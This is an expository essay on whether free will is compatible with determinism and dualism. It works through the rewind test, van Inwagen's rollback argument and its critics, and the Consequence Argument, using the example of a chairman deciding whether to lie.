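# Free will, determinism and dualism: whether they are compatible, and what difference it makes in practice

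## What determinism, dualism and free will mean

The problem of free will is whether people control their choices in the way that praise and blame seem to require. Its best-known form concerns determinism, roughly the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including human decisions. Some philosophers hold that nobody would choose freely if determinism were true, while others see no conflict. A related dispute concerns the mind. If people have non-physical souls, those souls might seem to be exempt from the laws that govern the body, and so to protect free will from determinism.

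A single decision is enough to explain the terms. The chairman of a society has mishandled its money, and at tonight's meeting he must either resign or lie to the members. He thinks about his reputation and what he owes them, then lies. The bare choice, to resign or to lie, comes from Peter van Inwagen, whose 1983 book shaped much of the current debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), he meant it as an uncontroversial example, in which the chairman has free will if he is often in positions like this one and has the power to do either. Members who find out will blame him and take for granted that the lie was up to him.

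### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that a complete description of the world at any one time, together with a complete statement of the laws of nature, entails a complete description of the world at every other time. One statement entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. Suppose the chairman tells a lie at tonight's meeting. If determinism is true, a complete description of the world a thousand years before he was born, together with the laws, entails that he tells it.

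Indeterminism is the view that determinism is false, so that the same past and the same laws leave more than one future possible. The chairman might lie in one of those futures and resign in another, or the futures might differ only in events that have no bearing on him. A world can be indeterministic because some of its basic laws are probabilistic, giving events only a chance of happening, or because something in it, such as human action, falls under no law at all. Determinism is a claim about what the laws of nature are like, so reflection alone cannot settle whether it is true. Some people think quantum physics has shown it to be false, but this remains controversial.

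David Lewis instead defined determinism using possible worlds, which are complete ways for everything to be. Determinism holds, in this sense, if any two possible worlds that have our laws and are exactly alike at one time are exactly alike at every time. This is somewhat stronger than the entailment definition. Steward (2021), in *What Is Determinism?*, argues for replacing the entailment definition with one that mentions natural necessity, the idea that earlier events make later ones happen.

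Four other ideas are easy to mistake for determinism. Fatalism is the thesis that some or all events are destined to occur no matter what anyone does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* traces this destiny to the will or foreknowledge of gods, or to some purpose built into the universe, rather than to natural laws. In the Greek legend, Oedipus fulfils a prophecy by trying to escape it. Determinism does not imply that events will occur no matter what anyone does. The chairman's deliberation may be among the causes of his lie, and if he had chosen to resign, he would have resigned. The eighteenth-century philosopher Holbach blurred the difference when he compared a human being to a swimmer carried along by the current whether he consents or not. Compatibilists and incompatibilists widely agree that this is the wrong picture of determinism.

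Another kind of fatalism holds that if it is already true this morning that the chairman will lie tonight, then he must lie. Most philosophers reject this inference. The fact that he will lie does not show that he has to, just as the fact that he lied last year does not show that he had to. Determinism is different and more serious because it connects his lie to the laws of nature, not merely to a truth about the future.

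Determinism is also distinct from predictability. It concerns what follows from the laws and the state of the world, even if no one can learn either. People in a deterministic world might never manage to forecast next week's weather. The chairman's wife may confidently predict his lie because she has known him for thirty years, but her success is no evidence that the laws are deterministic.

Older writers often treated determinism as the same thesis as "every event has a cause". Philosophers now generally accept that the two theses differ. Suppose the laws of nature are probabilistic and the chairman's fear of disgrace gave him a nine in ten chance of lying. If he lies, his fear is a cause of the lie even though it did not guarantee it. Under such laws, every event could have a cause of this kind, yet determinism would be false. Whether determinism implies that every event has a cause depends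 on which theory of causation is correct.

Physicalism is the thesis that everything that exists, including the mind, is either physical or fixed by the physical facts. Determinism is a thesis about how one state of the world constrains the others. Neither entails the other, since a non-physical mind might obey deterministic laws and a purely physical world might contain chance. Someone who rejects determinism also doesn't have to place human beings outside nature, because a scientific explanation of what they do can rest on probabilistic laws.

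### Free will and moral responsibility

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers typically understand free will as the kind and degree of control over actions and decisions that people need to be blameworthy or praiseworthy for them. They disagree about what that control consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) distinguishes two common and mutually compatible ways of explaining the idea that an action is "up to" someone.

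On one of them, the lie was up to the chairman because he was able to do otherwise: when he lied, he had the power to resign or at least to keep silent. This ability requires more than the possibility of something else happening. A chance that he would faint before speaking, for example, would give him no extra control. The ability extends to mental acts such as deciding, trying and paying attention, so a man whose body is free to move may still lack it if he cannot choose differently. Much of the argument over determinism is about what "able" means here, and whether it means able given exactly the same past and laws of nature.

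The other idea is sourcehood. On this idea, the lie was up to the chairman because it came from him in the way that responsibility requires. Sourcehood also has modest and demanding versions. Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of ancient Greece, held that actions are up to us when they come from our own choices, as we see the options, and not because outside circumstances compel us. He thought that this was true of people whose choices were fully determined. In 1964, Roderick Chisholm proposed a much more demanding version, in which each of us, when we act, is "a prime mover unmoved". We cause certain events, and nothing causes us to cause them. Many philosophers think that free will involves both the ability to do otherwise and sourcehood, and stress one or the other depending on the argument. In his later work, van Inwagen seems to identify free will with the ability alone, while Linda Zagzebski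 seems to identify it with sourcehood alone.

Most philosophers follow P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment" in holding that to blame the chairman is to feel resentment or indignation towards him, or at least to be disposed to. People with these feelings tend to rebuke him or shut him out, and it would seem unfair to treat him like that for something that was not up to him. This is the main reason philosophers use judgements about moral responsibility to test accounts of free will. If a person meets all of an account's conditions and still seems not to deserve blame, the account has left something out.

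The responsibility at issue is usually what philosophers call accountability. A person is accountable for an action if he deserves blame when it is wrong, and praise when it goes beyond what others could reasonably expect of him. Derk Pereboom calls the relevant kind of desert "basic". The chairman deserves blame in this sense if he deserves it simply for having lied, knowing that it was wrong, whether or not the blame would deter the next chairman or improve this one. Basic desert is a reason for blame that other reasons can outweigh, so the members might accept that he deserves their anger and still decide that it is best to forgive him.

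Free will is still different from responsibility, because it is a power that a person has over what he does, while responsibility is a moral standing that he acquires by using that power. A philosopher could therefore hold that the chairman lied of his own free will but that nobody is ever morally responsible for anything, perhaps because he thinks responsibility demands more than free will. Another could hold that the chairman is responsible although he lacked free will. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person may be responsible for an action even if he could not have done anything else. If he is right, responsibility does not require free will on at least one account of it, the ability to do otherwise. Responsibility also has weaker senses. The lie may show that the chairman is dishonest, and some philosophers think it is fitting to judge his character this way whether or not he could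 have told the truth.

Many recent writers use "compatibilism" to mean that determinism is compatible with moral responsibility, or with whatever freedom responsibility needs, rather than with free will as such. A compatibilist in this sense can still believe that a person whose actions are determined is never able to do otherwise.

### Dualism and physicalism

In theology, "dualism" can mean the belief that Good and Evil are independent and more or less equal forces. In the philosophy of mind, it is the theory that the mental and the physical are in some fundamental sense different kinds of thing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dualism*, 2003). This theory has two main forms.

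Substance dualism is the view that the mind or soul is a separate thing from the body. Zimmerman (2005), in *Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind*, describes it as the doctrine that every person has a soul, or on many versions is one, and that this soul has little in common with material objects but is in some way responsible for the person's mental life. René Descartes (1596–1650) gave the classic statement, in which a material substance and an immaterial thinking substance interact. On this view, the chairman's soul deliberates and his body delivers the speech.

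Property dualism, as Vintiadis describes it in *Property Dualism*, holds that there is one fundamental kind of thing, material substance, with two essentially different kinds of property, physical and mental. On this view, the chairman is entirely material and has no soul, but the shame he feels as he lies is a further property of him, in addition to the firing of his neurons.

A physicalist denies this and holds that the shame is a physical state, or that the physical facts fix it. An exact physical duplicate of the chairman and his surroundings would then have to feel ashamed too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science presents the choice between physicalism and dualism as a dilemma: if the mind is not physical, it is hard to see how it can cause anything in the physical world, and if it is physical, it is hard to see how to explain consciousness.

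### The positions

Compatibilism is the view that people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilism is the view that they could not. Libertarians, in a sense unrelated to the political doctrine, are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who believe that determinism is true and that no one therefore has free will. Free will sceptics are the broader group who believe that people lack free will, whether or not they also believe that determinism is true.

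Compatibilists need not believe in determinism, and some take no view on it. They can even doubt that anyone has free will, on grounds other than determinism. Incompatibilists can also suspend judgement about determinism, in which case they are neither libertarians nor hard determinists. Hard determinists can accept a little chance in the world, provided that determinism is close enough to the truth about human action. Compatibilism and incompatibilism both go back to antiquity. The Stoics were compatibilists, and many scholars regard Alexander of Aphrodisias, a commentator on Aristotle who wrote against them, as the first unambiguous libertarian.

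The simple division between compatibilism and incompatibilism does not easily accommodate sceptics such as Galen Strawson, who has argued that free will is impossible for creatures like us whatever the laws of nature are. If he is right, no possible world contains free will, so trivially no deterministic world does, and incompatibilism is true. But determinism would then have nothing to do with our lack of free will, whereas incompatibilists have traditionally wanted to claim that determinism would rule free will out.

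The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's remedy is to recognise three positions. Impossibilism is the thesis that no possible world contains creatures like us with free will. Incompatibilism, in this narrower sense, is the thesis that some possible worlds do, but none of them is deterministic. Compatibilism is the thesis that some possible worlds do, including some deterministic ones. At most one of the three can be true. Compatibilists and incompatibilists, so defined, agree that free will is possible but disagree about whether it could exist in a deterministic world. The scheme has critics, and many writers still use "incompatibilist" for anyone who thinks that determinism and free will cannot go together, whatever their reason.

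### How philosophers divide

The best evidence of what professional philosophers think is the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2009 and again in October and November 2020. For the 2020 survey, the latest, they invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. The results page, PhilPapers' *Free will*, gives 1,758 answers to the question "Free will: libertarianism, no free will, or compatibilism?" Respondents could accept a view or merely lean towards it, and the percentages count both.

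| View | All respondents, 2020 | Comparable departments, 2009 | Comparable departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Other | 11.4% | 15.0% | 14.4% |

The last two columns are the best ones for comparing change over time because they cover similar groups of leading departments, whereas the full 2020 survey reached a much broader population. They leave out anyone who endorsed more than one view, and count skipped questions as "other". Compatibilism gained a little over the eleven years, while both alternatives lost support. Among those who answered both surveys, the share who thought there is no free will fell from 14.8 to 9.5 per cent. In the full 2020 sample, the largest group within "other" was the undecided, at 4.6 per cent of all respondents.

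Fewer than one in four of those invited replied, so the respondents may not be typical. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, reweighted the answers to match the gender and specialisms of everyone they had invited, and no figure for free will changed by more than half a percentage point. They could not correct for differences they had no data on, and they acknowledge a strong bias towards analytic, English-language philosophy.

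The question did not define free will, so the compatibilist majority may include philosophers who think responsibility, but not necessarily free will, is compatible with determinism. The answer "no free will" also combines hard determinists and impossibilists. Libertarians about free will were more likely than others to be theists (a correlation of 0.45, where 1 is a perfect match) and dualists about consciousness (0.40), and less likely to be physicalists (−0.43).

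## The rewind test for whether a choice was avoidable

The PhilPapers question left "free will" undefined, and people who want a definition often turn to a thought experiment about rewinding time. The biologist Jerry Coyne described it in *My definition of free will* (2011), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. A person makes a decision, and then time rewinds to just before it, so that the history of the universe and the person's body and experiences are exactly what they were. If the person decides differently this time, he had free will. Coyne's example is a man at an ice cream counter who might order butter pecan instead of chocolate. Coyne is a determinist about the physical world, so he thinks a different decision is impossible, and therefore that free will is too.

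If determinism is true, the chairman lies every time the evening restarts, because the same state and laws entail the same lie. If his choice is undetermined, he may resign in some reruns.

One of Coyne's readers imagined a radioactive atom near the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, that decays on one run and not on the other. The decay flips a neural circuit and changes the decision. That would pass Coyne's test, though few people would call it free will. Coyne replied in the comments on Why Evolution Is True that he had meant a person making a decision, not a nucleus decaying, and that he assumed quantum indeterminacy could not influence a decision at the moment someone makes it. His reply does not rescue the definition, because if that assumption is false, anyone with a suitably placed atom has free will by his test.

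The result also depends on how far back we rewind. Hartman points out in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism* that some libertarians put the indeterminism at the moment of choice, while others put it earlier, for instance during deliberation. Suppose chance determines whether the chairman remembers, during dinner, how a predecessor's lie came out, and the laws of nature fix the rest of the evening after that. The ending can then vary if we rewind to the start of dinner, but not if we rewind only to the second before he speaks.

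### Austin's putt

Coyne's version of the test requires everything at the start to be exactly the same. A looser version requires the circumstances to be only roughly the same. The chairman faces the same choice, but he may have slept a little better, or a member may put the question to him more directly. The two versions can give opposite answers about the same person, as the example of a missed golf shot shows.

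In a footnote to his essay *Ifs and Cans*, the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin describes missing a very short putt and kicking himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it in different conditions or if he had tried, since he did try. He adds that further experiments may confirm his belief that he could have holed it that time.

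Austin insisted on the actual conditions because he was arguing against G. E. Moore's suggestion that "I could have" means something like "I would have, if I had chosen". Austin replied that what a man could do is not the same as what he would do, and that the "if" in "I can if I choose" does not state a cause. If I pant whenever I run, then when I am not panting I am not running. Nothing similar follows from "I can if I choose". It follows only that I can. Austin's remark about the putt is therefore a claim about a power he had there and then.

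But his two comments do not fit together well. "Conditions as they precisely were" suggests the exact rewind, which no golfer can carry out. A golfer can only put the ball back in roughly the same place and try again. Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism*, argue that this is the right experiment and that the mention of precise conditions misleads readers.

Taylor and Dennett analyse "could have" using possible worlds. In a simplified model, a possible world is a function that gives each point of space at each time the value 1 if matter is there and 0 if it is not. "Austin could have holed the putt" is then true if he holes it in at least one world within some set, X, so its truth depends on which worlds belong to X. If X is very wide, even a hopeless golfer could have holed the putt, because X includes worlds in which he took years of lessons and became a champion.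 If X contains only worlds that obey our laws and match ours exactly up to the stroke, and determinism is true, then Austin misses in all of them and could not have holed it. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), Taylor and Dennett call this choice of X "narrow" and think it typical of incompatibilists. They see no good reason to make it, and think X should also include worlds that differ slightly from ours.

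Their case is strong as an account of what people usually want to know. Suppose two golfers in a deterministic world both miss a putt. One is an expert who holes nine such putts in ten, and the other is a beginner who has never holed one. Under an exact rewind, both miss every time, so the test shows no difference between them. The difference appears only over a set of slightly different putts, with small changes in the breeze or the grip. Dennett, in a passage that Skeptic Ink quotes, describes this variation as "not a bug to be eliminated from such experiments, but a feature". He means that without it the experiments could not show that Austin could have done otherwise. Similarly, if the chairman would have told the truth on most evenings much like this one, he was capable of honesty but lied. If he would have lied in every variant because of a pathological terror of disgrace, his friends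 would judge him differently.

Incompatibilists can accept all this and still object. The loose test may show that the expert has a general skill, but they are asking whether he could have used it on that occasion, with everything as it was. The philosopher Julian Baggini, quoted in Coyne's *Julian Baggini on free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2022), thinks that in one sense it is never literally true that we could have done otherwise, but that the thought is neither meaningless nor useless. The disagreement is then about which sense matters for blame. Incompatibilists have a formal argument, based on the past and the laws of nature, that the exact sense is the one that matters, and facts about how golfers talk do not answer it.

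### Van Inwagen's rollback argument

Libertarians believe that free choices pass the exact test, meaning that more than one choice is possible from the same starting point. Peter van Inwagen, who thinks that we have free will and that determinism would rule it out, argued in 2000 that passing the test creates its own problem.

Suppose a woman named Alice must decide whether to lie, and there is a 30 per cent chance that she will. Two runs would have a 58 per cent chance of ending the same way (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), so a single rewind would, more often than not, fail to show that her choice was undetermined. Van Inwagen therefore imagines God returning the universe a thousand times to its exact state before she chose. Alice would sometimes lie and sometimes tell the truth, and he thinks the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle near a fixed value as the replays went on.

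Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, illustrates this with figures. Alice lies in 35 of the first 100 replays, 326 of the first 1,000 and 3,076 of the first 10,000, and observers become confident that the proportion is settling at about 30 per cent. Her reconstruction of the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Alice's choice is undetermined, then the more replays there are, the more likely it is that the proportion of lies converges on some definite number.
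2. If the proportion would converge in this way, then just before she chose, there was a definite objective probability that she would lie, equal to that number.
3. So if her choice is undetermined, there was a definite objective probability that she would lie.
4. If an act has a definite objective probability beforehand, it is not a free act.
5. So if Alice's choice is undetermined, it is not free.

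An objective probability is a chance that exists in the world, not someone's degree of confidence. Step 4 depends on comparing a choice to a coin toss. If there is a 30 per cent chance that Alice will lie, her lying seems like a biased coin landing heads, and nobody controls how a coin lands.

Van Inwagen illustrates the comparison with a simpler case, which Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes at length. Alice tells the truth in 493 replays and lies in 508. Van Inwagen thinks that after watching 726 of them, we could not escape the impression that the result of the 727th will be due simply to chance, with nothing more to say about it.

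The argument must show that Alice's original choice, which she made before any replays, was also random. Speaks (2009) explains how in *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. The original run started from the same state as the 727th replay, so if the outcome is random in one, it is random in the other. God's later decision to replay the scene cannot have made the original choice random, so it must have been random all along, and the replays only help us notice this.

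Van Inwagen himself aimed the argument at the theory that a free agent causes her choice as a whole person. He argued that even if Alice causes her choice in this way, she would cause the brain event that leads to lying on some replays and the one that leads to telling the truth on others, and which one she caused would still seem random. Since he also believes that we have free will, he concluded that the argument must contain a mistake he could not find, and that free will "remains a mystery".

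The objection that undetermined choices are mere luck is older than the rollback argument and does not depend on replays. If everything about the chairman before he spoke, including his character and his reasons, was compatible with his resigning, then nothing about him seems to explain why he lied instead. The rollback argument is an attempt to prove that such choices are luck.

### Whether the proportion has to settle

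Buchak denies the first premise, that the proportion of lies would converge. Van Inwagen does not say why he expects this, but he appears to rely on the law of large numbers. Suppose that someone repeats a trial many times independently, and that success has the same probability, *p*, each time. The law states that for any margin of error, however small, the chance that the proportion of successes differs from *p* by more than that margin tends to zero as the number of trials grows. This explains why the proportion of heads settles down when we keep tossing a biased coin. But the law applies only if there is a probability *p*. We assume that there is one for the coin, but the argument is meant to establish that there is one for Alice's lying, so van Inwagen cannot use the law to establish it.

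Without that assumption, the proportion of replays in which Alice lies might never settle on one value. In Buchak's example, she lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on.

| Replays so far | Lies so far | Proportion of lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,091 | 90.9% |

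Each new block outweighs everything before it, so the proportion at the end of each block alternates forever between roughly 1/11 and roughly 10/11. The pattern looks contrived, because Alice starts every replay in the same state, with no trace of how many came before. But Buchak needs only the claim that nothing in van Inwagen's story makes such a pattern unlikely. To call it unlikely, we would already have to assign probabilities to what Alice does.

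This leaves room for a kind of libertarian whom she calls a chance-incompatibilist. Such a person accepts that an act with a definite chance beforehand cannot be free, but holds that free acts have no definite chances. Buchak does not think physics rules this out. Following the philosopher Alan Hájek, she notes that quantum mechanics assigns a probability to a result given that someone makes a certain measurement, but may assign none to the person's decision to make it.

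Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, accepts Buchak's criticism of the first premise but argues that libertarians need probabilities anyway. They think that free agents can act rationally, and a rational agent's reasons must tend to influence her in proportion to how strong she thinks they are. If Alice judges the case for honesty far stronger than the case for lying, and her choice is undetermined, the natural way for that judgement to influence her is to make honesty more probable. The probability need not be exact, and it is enough that honesty was about 80 per cent likely, or simply more likely than lying. This gives Schlosser a shorter argument that Alice's choice was not free, because her options had objective probabilities before she chose and no choice with an objective probability beforehand is free.

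He has found the weak point in Buchak's alternative. Someone who holds that free choices have no chances, not even vague ones, has to explain how Alice's scruples could make any difference to what she was likely to do. But the shorter argument doesn't use replays to show that there are probabilities, and it depends entirely on the claim that probability excludes freedom. *A New Role for Rollbacks*, a later paper, similarly argues that van Inwagen uses replays only in the half of his argument meant to show that undetermined acts have probabilities, and that this half is circular. The other half, from probability to lack of freedom, rests on intuition, according to the paper.

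### Whether Alice would vary at all

Another way to resist the argument is to deny that Alice's replays would differ. Hartman builds this reply from the work of Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, but argues that it fails.

Molinists believe that for every possible person and every complete set of circumstances, there is a fact about what that person would freely do in them. God knows these facts but does not choose them. Suppose it is a fact that Alice would freely tell the truth in her difficult situation. Whenever God rewinds the universe, he puts her back in that situation, so she tells the truth again. After 726 honest answers, nobody would think the 727th was a matter of chance. Yet on this view, the laws and the earlier state of the world do not determine her choice. She could have lied, in the sense that the fact about what she would do might have been different.

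Hartman objects that the complete circumstances include the entire history of the world. If one irrelevant detail of the remote past were different, such as whether an angel sang before the creation or a speck of dust swerved before the Big Bang, Alice would be in different circumstances, with a separate truth about what she would do in them. These truths need not agree. We can imagine a wall of monitors, each showing Alice in a world that differs from ours only in one such detail. Since she is torn between honesty and lying, it is overwhelmingly likely that she tells the truth on some screens and lies on others. The differences between these worlds have no influence on her, so we should feel the same way about the monitors as we did about the replays.

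The objection is convincing, and it leads back to the problem van Inwagen raised. But the Molinist reply still matters for the rewind test. If Molinists are right about truths of this kind, an undetermined agent would make the same choice in every exact replay, just as we expect a determined agent to.

### Whether varying replays impair control

Most libertarians accept that the replays would vary and deny that this makes the choice unfree. Christopher Franklin argues that the replays are only a colourful description of indeterminism, and that describing a view does not count against it. John Martin Fischer argues that a fifty-fifty pattern does not by itself undermine responsibility. Suppose a woman is responsible for choosing to raise her hand. If we add a machine that does nothing half the time and otherwise acts on her brain to prevent the choice, she will raise her hand in about half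 the replays. But if the machine does nothing on the actual occasion, she seems as responsible as she was without it.

Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, reports both arguments and finds neither sufficient. In Fischer's case the machine produces the variation, whereas Alice herself chooses differently from one replay to the next, which is why her control seems doubtful. Cogley proposes comparing the pattern of the replays with what the agent cares about. He imagines three people who come across an assault on their way to an important business meeting. All three stop to help, and none was causally determined to.

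Anne thinks she has about as much reason to go to the meeting as to help the victim, and in the replays she helps about half the time. Jan judges that she ought to help and has resolved to do so in situations like this, but she is weak-willed and also helps only half the time. Stan has the same commitments as Jan but helps in 978 of 1,000 replays. According to Cogley, Jan has a defect of control that Anne and Stan do not. Her choices do not match her commitments, and she would be horrified to see the replays. Anne would not be shocked by hers, because they reflect how evenly she is divided. Stan also deserves more praise than the other two, since the replays show both how much he cares about the victim and how reliably he acts on it.

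This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that variation by itself destroys control. One of Coyne's readers had asked about a person who made the same decision in 99 rewinds out of 100, and Cogley's account at least explains why such a person need not be erratic. But he admits that Anne cannot select exactly which option she will pursue, and he does not try to show that having more than one option open gives an agent more control than a determined agent has. If control is measured by how well a person's choices match her commitments, someone wholly in favour of helping would have the most control if she helped every time, as she would if her choice to help were determined. Cogley assumes, as a libertarian, that this would not be full control.

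Another worry is that the match with her commitments may not show that she had control. A lottery machine with the right weights could help the victim 978 times in 1,000, and nobody would say it had any control over the result.

Pruss (2022) raises a different problem, about evidence, for van Inwagen's use of the replays. He argues that every alternative to varying replays is either neutral about whether the agent has control or evidence against it. The possible results of an experiment cannot all be evidence against the same hypothesis, because then we could reject it without doing the experiment. So varying replays cannot be evidence against control. This is right if we treat the replays as data, but van Inwagen could answer that he meant them only to illustrate what we already accept when we call Alice's choice undetermined.

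*A New Role for Rollbacks* tries to improve the argument by considering the whole series of replays instead of each replay separately. Suppose you design a picture and freely choose the colour of every pixel. If you could have chosen differently for each pixel, you could have made a radically different picture. Now suppose Alice has a 30 per cent chance of lying in each replay. Over a very long series, the proportion of lies is almost certain to be very close to 30 per cent, so it seems she could not have produced a radically different pattern. The paper concludes that whatever ability to do otherwise she has in each replay, it is not the kind that free will requires. It limits this conclusion to worlds whose laws give everything a probability, which avoids Buchak's objection.

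The weak point is the step from "almost certain" to "could not". A defender of free will can say that Alice is able to lie in every replay, though it is extraordinarily unlikely that she will. That unlikelihood follows from the 30 per cent we assigned to each choice, so anyone who thought that figure compatible with freedom has no new reason to change their mind.

### Shabo's randomizer

Laura Ekstrom objects that van Inwagen's reasoning works only if he changes what he means by "chance" partway through. If a chance event is one with a probability below 1, undetermined actions are chance events, but they are not obviously unfree. If a chance event is one that happens unpredictably and without any intention or purpose, it is not a free action, but an undetermined action need not be a chance event in this sense.

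Shabo, in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, makes the argument without using either word. On his definition, to exercise free will you must act voluntarily and intentionally, and there must be an alternative you could have taken voluntarily and intentionally instead. You must also select between the two using a power that you could equally well have used to select the alternative. He asks whether an undetermined agent has that power.

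He imagines a machine, the Randomizer, that uses quantum events to turn on either a red light or a white one, with equal probability. A woman named Clara can accept a bet by turning its key. If the red light comes on, she doubles her money, and otherwise she loses it. It is up to Clara whether a light comes on, but not which one. She does not know that scientists have put a second device, the Mini-randomizer, in her head. When it works, it scrambles her deliberation just before she decides and makes accepting and declining equally probable. It fails half the time, and then she decides for herself, but by coincidence her two choices are still equally probable.

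Clara's story therefore has four possible outcomes, each with a probability of one in four. She turns the key or does not, and the device has either worked or failed. Shabo replays the scene, starting just before the scientists press their button. Some replays show Clara deciding for herself and others show the device randomizing her decision. By the last moment before the decision, her brain is in an equivalent state either way. Shabo thinks that after 1,632 replays we would find it hard to say why her choice was up to her in some of them and not in others. His argument has five steps:

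1. When the device works and Clara turns the key, her choice is no more up to her than which light comes on.
2. Which light comes on is not up to her.
3. So when the device works, her choice is not up to her.
4. If her choice is not up to her when the device works, it is not up to her when the device fails.
5. So her choice is not up to her even when she decides for herself.

Libertarians will reject step 4 by pointing to an obvious difference between the two cases. Clara acts on her own reasons and makes up her own mind when the device fails, but she does not, or at least not in the same way, when it works. Shabo grants the difference but denies that it helps. Clara has reasons for taking the bet and reasons for declining it. Acting on one set does not show that it was up to her which set she would act on, and making up her mind does not show that she had power over how she made it up.

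Shabo's argument is more modest than van Inwagen's. It doesn't show that free will is impossible in an undetermined world, and he doesn't claim that it does. He wants libertarians to explain what gives Clara her power of selection when the device fails, and he thinks free will remains a mystery until they can. That demand seems fair. But someone who believes that deciding for reasons simply is the exercise of that power will think no further explanation is needed, and the replays cannot show which of them is right.

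### What the test can detect

The exact rewind is suited only to testing whether the state of the world before a choice, together with the laws of nature, settles what the person will do. If the choice differs in even one replay, it isn't settled. Getting the same choice every time is weaker evidence that it is settled, because a person with a 1 per cent chance of choosing differently would still make the same choice in all of a hundred replays about 37 per cent of the time. And if the Molinists are right, no number of replays would reveal that a free choice was undetermined.

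The exact rewind doesn't tell us whether a person was in control, because it gives the same results for people who seem to differ greatly in control. In a deterministic world, a man with a compulsion to wash his hands washes them in every replay, and a judge who has weighed the evidence for a month always gives the same verdict. An incompatibilist may say that neither has free will, but he needs a further argument, since the replays show only that both acts were determined. In an undetermined world, the replays of Clara deciding for herself vary just as the Randomizer's lights do. To find a difference between the judge and the man with the compulsion, we have to change something, by giving the judge different evidence or offering the man a good reason to stop.

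## Whether a determined person could have done otherwise

Incompatibilists' main argument that a determined person could not have done otherwise is the Consequence Argument, which Carl Ginet published in 1966 and Peter van Inwagen developed in the 1970s and 1980s. They argue that if determinism is true, everything we do is a consequence of the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so their consequences, including what we are doing now, are not up to us either.

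Suppose that determinism is true and that a chairman lies at tonight's meeting. The state of the world a billion years ago, together with the laws of nature, entails his lie. He had no say in that state or in those laws, so it seems that he has no say in the lie. An incompatibilist can grant that he thought hard about what to do and that his thinking caused the lie, but she denies that he was able to do anything else. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares someone making a decision to a traveller hesitating at a fork in the road, who has free will if she is at least sometimes able to take more than one of the forks. If determinism is true, it seems that she is never able to take more than one.

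### From the past and the laws to the lie

Van Inwagen's best-known version of the argument uses a few symbols. "□*p*" means that *p* is logically necessary. "*p* → *q*" means that it is not the case that *p* is true and *q* false. "N*p*" means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". He proposes two rules of inference for N:

- **Alpha:** from □*p*, infer N*p*.
- **Beta:** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*.

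Alpha seems plausible, since no one has a choice about whether two and two make four. Van Inwagen supports Beta with examples such as this one: if no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and no one has a choice about whether all life on earth ends if it does, then no one has a choice about whether all life on earth ends.

Let H describe the whole state of the world a billion years ago, let L state all the laws of nature, and let P be "the chairman lies tonight". The argument assumes determinism and derives NP:

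1. □((H & L) → P). Necessarily, if the world was in that state and those are the laws, the chairman lies tonight. This is determinism applied to the lie.
2. □(H → (L → P)). This rearranges line 1: necessarily, if the world was in that state, then if those are the laws, he lies.
3. N(H → (L → P)). This follows from line 2 by Alpha.
4. NH. This is a premise: no one has, or ever had, a choice about what the world was like before there were people.
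5. N(L → P). This follows from lines 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This is also a premise: no one has, or ever had, a choice about the laws of nature.
7. NP. This follows from lines 5 and 6 by Beta. No one, the chairman included, has or ever had a choice about whether he lies tonight.

We could replace P with any other truth, so if the argument works, no one in a deterministic world ever has a choice about anything.

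Van Inwagen's derivation avoids the fatalist's mistake, though the two may look alike. The fatalist infers that the chairman must lie from the mere truth that he will, but only the conditional "if it is true that he will lie, he will lie" is necessary. Van Inwagen applies N to both the conditional and its first part. The corresponding inference for logical necessity, from □*p* and □(*p* → *q*) to □*q*, is valid. But having no choice about something is different from its being logically necessary, so Beta needs a separate defence.

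### The coin nobody tossed

In 1996, Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta is invalid. They first proved that Alpha and Beta together entail agglomeration, the principle that if no one has a choice about *p* and no one has a choice about *q*, then no one has a choice about whether both are true. It is a logical truth that if *p*, then if *q*, then both *p* and *q*, so by Alpha no one has a choice about it. Given N*p*, Beta yields N(*q* → (*p* & *q*)), and given N*q*, a second use of Beta yields N(*p* & *q*).

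Agglomeration is false. Suppose that I do not toss a fair coin, although I could have. The coin does not land heads and does not land tails, and no one has a choice about either fact, since no one can make a fair coin land on a particular side. But I did have a choice about whether it lands neither heads nor tails, since I could have tossed it. The example does not depend on whether determinism is true, so incompatibilists have no special reason to reject it. Van Inwagen conceded that Beta was invalid.

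The example depends on the difference between what would happen and what might happen. If I had tossed the coin, it might have landed heads, but it is not true that it would have. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, separates two readings of N*p*. It can mean that no one is or ever was able to act so that *p* *would* be false, or that no one is or ever was able to act so that *p* *might* be false. The coin refutes Beta only on the "would" reading. On the "might" reading, someone had a choice about whether the coin landed heads, because someone could have tossed it.

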